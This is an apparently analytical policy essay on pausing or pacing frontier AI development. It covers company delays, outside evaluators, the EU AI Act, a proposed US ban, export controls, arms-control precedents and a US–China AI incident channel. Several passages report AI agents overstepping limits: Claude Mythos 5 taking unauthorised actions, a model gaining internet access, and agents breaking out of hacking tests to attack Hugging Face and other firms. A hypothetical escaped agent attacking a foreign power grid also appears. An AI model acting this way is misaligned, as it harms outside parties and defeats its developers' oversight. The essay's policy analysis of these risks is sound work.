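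The *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which employees of the leading companies signed in July, was more modest. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The signatories risked nothing of their own, and employees cannot commit their employers. Their statement is still useful evidence, because they can see internal research that outsiders cannot.

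On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the world should pause AI development if it could do so globally and verifiably, with China included. A week earlier he had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He rated the chances for a global pause as "very low", especially for one that lasted long, but added that "we should try", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He opposed a pause by the American industry if China did not join.

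Anthropic's CEO thought a different kind of slowdown was more realistic, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Democracies would introduce their own controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. Neither side would have to sign an agreement. But export controls restrain the other country more than the country that imposes them, so Beijing may not see them as a concession it should reciprocate.

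When asked about Amodei's comments two days later, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, called for a global governance framework "based on broad consensus" and for measures to keep AI from getting out of control. In her reported remarks, she gave no answer on a pause. This is unsurprising, because a company cannot offer Beijing anything on behalf of its competitors or the US government.

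### Pauses after accidents

The first long pauses in 2026 followed accidents. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

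Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

These pauses set the companies back days or weeks on their most valuable products. But a developer whose models are attacking other people's computers has good business reasons to stop, because it faces lawsuits, angry customers and possibly action by the authorities. The pauses therefore show that companies can stop advanced training, which some people doubted, but give little evidence of whether they would do so for the sake of others.

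The companies were also the main source of information. Anthropic disclosed its pause around the start of September, after incidents it had reported in late July. To match the pause as it happened, a rival would have had to know about it sooner.

### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a better test because no accident forced it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei will extend the delay if safety progress is not good enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

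Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the American companies are so close together. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. He puts the American companies' usual lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that lead. The actual loss may be smaller if researchers use the time to improve the recipe for the next training run, or larger if each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

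Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, although they had been trading for less than two weeks and the essay containing the announcement also covered much else. The rise does not support the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

Outsiders found the delay hard to assess. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. An insider may expose an outright lie, but is less likely to expose a real delay that happens to suit the company's schedule.

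The 14-day wait is easier to define. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic calls the measure experimental and itself judges which models qualify. The wait does not hold back safety research, so Anthropic gives up at most two weeks of faster progress for each such model. To check the wait, an evaluator would need to know when training ended and be able to see which research teams were using the model.

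### Outside evaluators inside a company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

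An outside assessment takes little computing time but exposes some of a company's most valuable secrets, so Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential material from what METR publishes. Anthropic used that right heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that this evidence could speed up other developers.

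METR could reveal that Anthropic had made these cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. The public therefore knows that some evidence is hidden but has to trust METR's reading of it, which is harder than usual because METR thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

Some critics think the arrangement cannot work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the staff and independence to be a check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI laboratory employees. Gyges doubts that a financial auditor with such ties would be allowed to do the job. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but those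 supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers.

Gyges wrote this a month before the access began, and METR has since shown some independence. In November it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can report a broken promise but cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run, and Anthropic can end the access.

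### Promises made together

Companies have also made promises as a group. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Zhipu AI from China and Mistral from France. Each agreed to publish a safety framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below its own thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

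On paper, this pledge is stronger than anything in Appendix A because it does not depend on competitors. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them, and no outside body can enforce it. Anthropic signed the pledge but later said it cannot follow its own industry-wide recommendations alone, which is at least hard to reconcile with the spirit of the pledge.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 covers fewer companies and is mostly about oversight. Six firms signed it alongside President Donald Trump, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's xAI were among them. They agreed to four layers of oversight, described in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*:

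- internal controls on the development of frontier models
- internal audits of those controls
- audits by independent outsiders
- oversight by the company's board

None of these four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a developer could satisfy all of them while training the largest model it can afford. Still, outside audits at six competing firms would give each firm some evidence about its rivals. Anthropic needs evidence of this kind before parts of Appendix A can apply.

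The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although the White House was considering making it binding. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An American company that falsely claimed to have outside auditors might face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues firms that deceive consumers. But the accord would not stop a company from openly dropping the audits.

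### How well companies have kept earlier promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-made content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

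OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

The study counted only public evidence, and firms have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. But rivals have little basis for trusting a promise that only the company making it can check, even if the company keeps it. These promises also required fairly little sacrifice. No company had to stop training a model, lose a customer or let a competitor catch up, so companies may well do worse on pledges that require such things.

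### Competition law

Companies that cannot trust each other's separate promises might want to sign a contract to slow down together, but competition law makes that risky. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal between competitors to restrict output as illegal, whatever its benefits. A joint promise to train smaller models or release them later could look much like such a deal.

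Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price when they bid for work, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition makes them careless would be making a similar argument, although a court might be more willing to accept a narrow technical safety standard.

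European law also covers agreements to limit technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on it. An agreement among AI companies to slow development would have a more respectable purpose, but they would still have to show that consumers benefited and that the restriction was necessary.

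Each company may slow down on its own, and companies may lobby together for a law that slows them all. Public offers to slow down if others do are less clearly safe under antitrust law. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its managers used an investor call to describe how they would end a price war with their only rival. That case was about prices, and a safety offer would raise different questions, but a cautious lawyer might still want to review a chief executive's post about a joint pause before it is published.

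This is why Amodei's plan for coordination between companies in democratic countries depends on help from governments. Congress could order the slowdown, in which case the companies would not need an agreement. A president could also use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it for an AI slowdown would stretch that power much further. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which applies its own rules to agreements that affect the European market.

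## What a single country can do on its own

A government can order every developer on its territory to slow down at the same time. No company then has to fear that a domestic rival will overtake it while it waits, and the companies don't need an agreement among themselves that could break competition law. A government can also make a company's promise binding by passing a law that requires the company to keep it and lets an agency punish the company if it doesn't.

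California passed a mild version of such a law, SB 53, in September 2025. It required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still wrote its own framework and could change it, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under a law like this, Anthropic would have had to honor its duty to pause while that duty was in its policy, but it could still have deleted the duty, as it did in February 2026.

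### Europe's control over its market

The European Union has 27 member countries, but it can act as one party here because its AI Act applies directly in all of them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could cause harm on a large scale, known as systemic risk. It requires the company that provides the model to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

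The Commission can demand documents from a company and evaluate the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales, or up to €15 million if those sales are below €500 million. If a company offers safety measures during talks with the Commission, the same article allows the Commission to make them binding.

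The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act. The EU can therefore regulate a company in San Francisco, but only as long as the company wants European customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with age checks and a way for users to object to training on their data. The order led to real changes in the product, but OpenAI continued to develop new models in California.

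Companies often apply European rules everywhere because making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two. Safety tests required by the EU can therefore benefit other countries, since the model released in Brazil is the same one the company tested for Europe. Waiting periods are less effective outside Europe. If the EU ordered a 90-day wait before release, a company could launch in Europe 90 days after everywhere else.

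The Act's reach inside a company is also in dispute. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked the AI-hosting site Hugging Face and three other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations of both developers as early as December. The models had broken out during tests of their hacking abilities, according to *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports. The Commission can answer that its July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. If the lawyers win, the Act will cover the models that companies sell but not a model that a company keeps to itself and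 uses to build the next one.

### A proposed American ban

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would apply to development itself. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause, and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

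The bill would permanently ban systems that beat humans at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The EU's Act uses the same threshold to trigger tests rather than a pause. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that total in about three days, so the pause would cover practically every serious attempt at a frontier model. After the pause, developers would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

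A separate clause forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of six warning signs. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Because the clause covers internal use, it closes the gap that lawyers see in the European law, but it may be too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would outlaw models already in use if, as its sponsors say, today's models can automate research. The criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

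The bill deals with other countries mainly through diplomacy. The new department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also mentions export controls and coordination with allies. But the American pause would not depend on the success of these efforts. It would start at once and end when the department had its staff and rules, regardless of what China did.

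Getting a new department ready could take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, got its first director in January 2012 and issued its main mortgage rule in January 2013. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is a year at most, so a department that took even a year to get ready could use up the whole lead.

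Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, opposes the bill partly for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He also argues that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own risk tolerance. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address China.

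The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) noted in the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican support. An American law could still do much more than a European one, because most of the leading laboratories are in the United States. The US government can forbid the work itself, while the EU mostly controls where the companies may sell the results.

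### China's announced law

China has the same kind of power over laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The government had already put a general AI law on its work plan in 2023, so the announcement alone doesn't show that a law is close.

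Chinese law would change if the final text did cover the "whole life cycle" of AI. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, but exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public. A new law limited to public services would do little to change the race, but one that covered training and internal use would give Beijing the legal means to match an American waiting period.

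Foreigners could read such a law once Beijing published it, but would find it much harder to see whether officials enforced it. In the United States, a company can sue its regulator, and reporters and members of Congress can ask why a deadline was missed. China has fewer of these outside checks, so other governments could learn less from its law about what its laboratories do.

### Restraining others through chips

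These laws restrain a country's own developers, or the companies that sell in its market, while export controls restrain another country's developers. A government can use both, but one that only restricts exports has not slowed down its own companies.

In October 2022 the United States stopped the sale to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing performance and one on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with a chip for China, the A800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The A800 was legal to sell there until the government rewrote the limits a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 units of a similar chip, the H800.

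The United States did not need China's consent to restrict chip exports to it. It also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so its rules cover factories in Taiwan. But it needed allies to help restrict chipmaking equipment, because the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Dutch company ASML, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. After talks with Washington, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on such machines in July and September 2023. The three governments matched their national rules without a treaty, a fairly successful case of reciprocal unilateral measures among allies.

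The controls have also been easy to reverse. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, decided in July to allow them again, and said in December that it would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. Chinese planners could hardly have predicted how many chips the country's laboratories would get. Some members of Congress want more control over such decisions, and a bipartisan bill on the oversight of chip exports went to a Senate committee on 30 April 2026 (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

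China can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each government suspended some of its newest export restrictions for a year. The two governments can clearly lift restrictions in exchange for each other's, although this deal increased trade rather than limiting AI.

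Export controls could in principle let a leading country be more cautious at home. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If export controls widen the lead to 0.3, safety can rise to 0.75. But if they also make the rivals more hostile to each other, doubling enmity to 0.8, safety falls to about 0.38. Even if enmity doesn't rise, the leader has to use the extra lead for safety rather than to stay further ahead.

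Sanders has also proposed a bill that would restrain AI development at home and abroad. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the March 2026 bill would stop construction of large AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed laws on safety, workers and the environment. It would also restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. This would give those countries a reason to pass such laws, which the superintelligence ban mostly does not. The bill's official text, on the government site GovInfo, quotes heads of AI companies who said they would support slowing down if other countries did the same.

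### When a declaration binds a state

A national law binds companies, but it gives other countries no right to complain if the legislature repeals it. A government can, however, take on a legal obligation to other countries without a treaty. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, established this in the 1974 *Nuclear Tests* cases.

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, which had begun in 1966. While the cases were pending, the French president, foreign minister and defence minister said publicly that the tests of summer 1974 would be the last in the atmosphere. In December 1974 the Court ruled by nine votes to six that these statements legally bound France, so there was nothing left to decide. It held that a public promise made with the intention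 of being bound is binding, even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in return.

The exact wording proved important. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case. The Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up ten Guiding Principles on such declarations. They are not binding themselves, but they are the usual starting point. These are the most important for AI:

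- The declaration must be public and show that the state wants to be bound.
- The speaker must have authority to bind the state. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers always have it.
- The terms must be clear and specific, and in case of doubt the narrower reading applies.
- A state cannot impose duties on other states without their consent.
- A state may not withdraw the declaration arbitrarily. Whether it may withdraw depends on any terms it set for ending the promise, on how far others have relied on it, and on whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

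To use this route, an American president would have to announce publicly that, for example, the United States will not let anyone on its territory train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP before 1 January 2029, and that it regards this as a legal obligation to all other states. Saying that superintelligence should be safe would not be enough. Nor would a promise by Anthropic or OpenAI, since a company cannot bind a state.

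A leader's offhand remark doesn't legally bind a country either. In 1975 the president of Mali told a reporter that his government would accept a commission's ruling on its border with Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), even if the line ran through Mali's capital. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that this had not bound Mali, partly because the two countries could have signed an ordinary agreement. The United States and China could also sign one, so a court would probably require very clear words before finding that either had bound itself through its own statement.

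The president could limit the risk by having the promise end, for example, after 90 days' notice or as soon as any other country trained a larger model. If the Chinese foreign minister then made the same declaration, the two countries would have binding duties much like those of a short treaty, without having negotiated a common text. They would still have to agree on how to count FLOP, which is hard to do through public statements.

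The declaration would have two practical problems. Like a treaty, it would not by itself bind American companies, so a president who made it before Congress passed the necessary law might not be able to keep it. Other countries might also have nowhere to sue. France withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in January 1974, in the middle of the dispute, and neither the United States nor China accepts it today.

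### First moves in arms control

States have often taken the first step and waited to see who would follow. The results vary a great deal.

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stocks. This unilateral step led to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, with the Soviet Union among its founding members. But the convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

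Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. The United States had given up a whole class of weapons, but because the Soviets could not check this, it failed to convince the people it most needed to convince.

The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 went much faster. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its land-based short-range nuclear weapons (about 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads) and take such weapons off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. Neither leader waited for a treaty, which might have taken years. Bush was afraid that the Soviet Union, which had just survived a coup, would lose control of some of its warheads,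 and Gorbachev had even more reason to worry about that. Each government therefore wanted to make many of the cuts it promised anyway. Washington later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, but it had no agreed right to inspect.

Nuclear testing offers the most examples of a country acting first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 after secret preparations, and the United States followed two weeks later. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and eight weeks later the three countries signed a treaty banning such tests. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration wanted to develop new warheads and carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed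 testing in February 1987.

Gorbachev paused Soviet nuclear tests again in October 1991. This time France paused its tests the following spring, and Congress stopped American tests in October 1992. China kept testing until July 1996, and France broke its pause in 1995 for a last series of tests. The big powers then agreed on a complete test ban, which has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not. Even so, North Korea is the only country confirmed to have exploded a nuclear device between 1999 and 2025.

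The newest case is the United States' promise, made on 18 April 2022, not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. It is also the easiest to overrate, because almost all the countries that joined were giving up something they could not do. The promise came five months after a Russian test left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made it, including the United States and all the members of the EU, and 155 had voted for a UN resolution supporting it. But only the United States, Russia, China and India had ever destroyed a satellite in this way. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

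### What made others follow

The size of the first sacrifice does little to explain whether the other side follows. Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear tests in both 1985 and 1991, with opposite results. The main difference was that by 1992 the United States had much less use for new warheads. As in the assurance game, a first step can quickly bring about a result both sides already want, but it is unlikely to change what a rival wants.

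It also helped that other countries could detect some violations. Seismometers abroad can pick up an underground nuclear explosion, and telescopes and radar can see a cloud of debris in orbit, so governments could tell within hours or days whether a rival had broken its word on either. A fermenter in a closed Soviet laboratory gave off no such signal, and the biological weapons treaty, the only one of these promises about secret laboratory work, suffered the worst known breach. Like the fermenter, a training run in a private data centre is harder to detect than an explosion. It needs a lot of electricity, but so does answering customers' questions, so high electricity use doesn't show that a data centre is training a model.

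Many of the first steps to limit nuclear weapons were also easy to describe, such as not exploding a bomb in the atmosphere. A promise not to let AI "greatly accelerate" AI research would be harder to define, because people could argue for years about what "greatly" means.

### Where AI differs

Bush could order soldiers to bring the warheads home, but the most capable American AI models belong to private companies. A president who wants to stop their training needs a law, or at least the companies' cooperation. The companies have shareholders, customers and lobbyists who may resist. But there are only a few of these companies and, unlike most people who made warheads, several of their leaders have said they want to slow down.

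Software is also easy to copy. Once the army has burned a stock of anthrax, it has to grow more to replace it, but a company can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few disks in a safe. If the company has published the weights, nobody can take them back, even if policy changes later. Promises to get rid of an existing model are therefore almost worthless without some other evidence. A short pause in training does have an advantage over the historical cases, because it is easier to reverse than the destruction of a weapon. A country that goes first can start again within days if nobody follows.

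Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because his advisers thought they were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The military value of advanced AI is still in dispute. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported, while Bauschard doubts that a better model brings lasting dominance on its own. A president who agrees with Trump will see a pause as giving up victory, while one who agrees with Bauschard may think it gives up fairly little. AI also has far more civilian uses than a nuclear test, and many hospitals and banks would notice if their AI tools stopped improving, whereas none lost anything when nuclear tests stopped.

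One argument for the 1969 US decision to renounce biological weapons is still relevant to AI. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that these weapons were cheap, and that by perfecting them the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it. The country with the strongest army had the least to gain from a cheap weapon that everyone could copy. If rivals can steal American models, or train their own on those models' answers, the United States has a similar reason not to build the most dangerous ones first, whether or not China promises anything in return.

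## Incident warnings and bans on particular uses

Governments have made more progress on two modest measures than on any limit to AI development. One is to warn each other when an AI system causes a serious accident. The other is to ban particular uses of AI, such as letting it launch an attack without human approval.

### What an incident channel has to settle

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and starts breaking into the computers of a Chinese electricity supplier. Chinese engineers can see that the attack is coming from American servers, but they cannot tell whether the company lost control of its agent or US intelligence ordered the attack. Beijing may have only hours to decide how to respond, and a call from Washington could stop it from retaliating over an accident.

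Washington could make that call without any agreement. But the official who answers has to know who is calling, why to believe them and what to do next, so the two governments need to settle some details in advance.

Incident warnings need a definition of an incident. If the threshold is too low, officials will get so many reports of minor faults that they stop paying attention, and if it is too high, the warning will come after the damage. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model. It requires each side to immediately notify the other of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI version might cover any system that has escaped its developer's control and can reach computers in the other country. This may still be too broad, because an escaped agent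 with internet access can reach computers almost everywhere.

The warning also has to start with someone who knows about the accident, usually the company. California's SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an accident it has not heard about, so a fast channel between governments depends on fast domestic reporting rules, which each country can adopt alone. If a warning arrives overnight, a duty office with engineers on call would be a more useful recipient than a president.

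The recipient of a warning needs enough information to defend itself, such as the addresses the agent is working from and how to recognise it. It does not need to know how the company trained the model. The hardest case is an agent that exploits a software flaw nobody has repaired, because anyone who reads a description of the flaw can exploit it too.

Admitting a failure is embarrassing and may reveal secrets, so a government needs a reason to do it. The best reason is that a rival may notice the incident anyway and assume the worst. Suppose an admission does the government 5 points of harm and retaliation does 100. If the rival has a 50% chance of noticing by itself, and a 20% chance of retaliating once it does, silence does 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 points of harm on average. Admitting the incident is then better, as long as it prevents retaliation. If the rival has only a 10% chance of noticing,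 silence does 2 points of harm on average, so the government keeps quiet. Governments are therefore most likely to use a warning channel for accidents that cross a border. They have less reason to report a near miss inside a laboratory, even if the other country's safety researchers could learn a lot from it.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had negotiated a binding convention on early notification. It requires a country to warn any state that could be seriously affected by a radioactive release, and the warning must include the time, place and likely cause.

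### The agreement of September 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The system was meant for incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Both governments announced a deal within a week.

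Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the results of Xi Jinping's state visit. Under the seventh item, on AI, the two countries agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used almost the same words, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

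Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

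The governments announced the deal separately and published no signed joint text, so it is at most a political agreement. Some American officials want it to stay that way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The November round added little to the incident channel. Bessent had said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention the channel. BigGo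 Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Two Cold War precedents

Some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link on 20 June 1963, and it was working by the end of August.

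The short memorandum has an annex that set out the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a reserve radio circuit through Tangier, and the equipment each side would supply. It requires each government to keep the link running and deliver messages promptly to its leader. A simple promise like this can be made binding without years of work. Despite its title, the memorandum was a treaty under international law. It needed no vote in the US Senate, because the president concluded it as an executive agreement, and it took effect the day it was signed.

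The link proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty* by mistake during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American warplanes heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders could see the planes but couldn't tell why they were flying. Chinese engineers who detected an attack by an AI agent might likewise not know what caused it.

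The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement went further by regulating behaviour. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and several had collided. The agreement forbade their crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships, and required several days' notice of dangerous exercises. It was also a binding executive agreement, signed by the US Navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy. Each crew could see and photograph what the other did, and naval officers met every year to review complaints.

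The agreement applied only to the high seas. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow regarded as its own.

One such ban for AI might forbid developers to test hacking agents on machines connected to the open internet. A country could adopt that rule alone and benefit immediately, since its own networks are often the first at risk. Rivals would detect some violations, but only after an agent had escaped. An international agreement would add a common definition and a regular meeting where countries could raise complaints.

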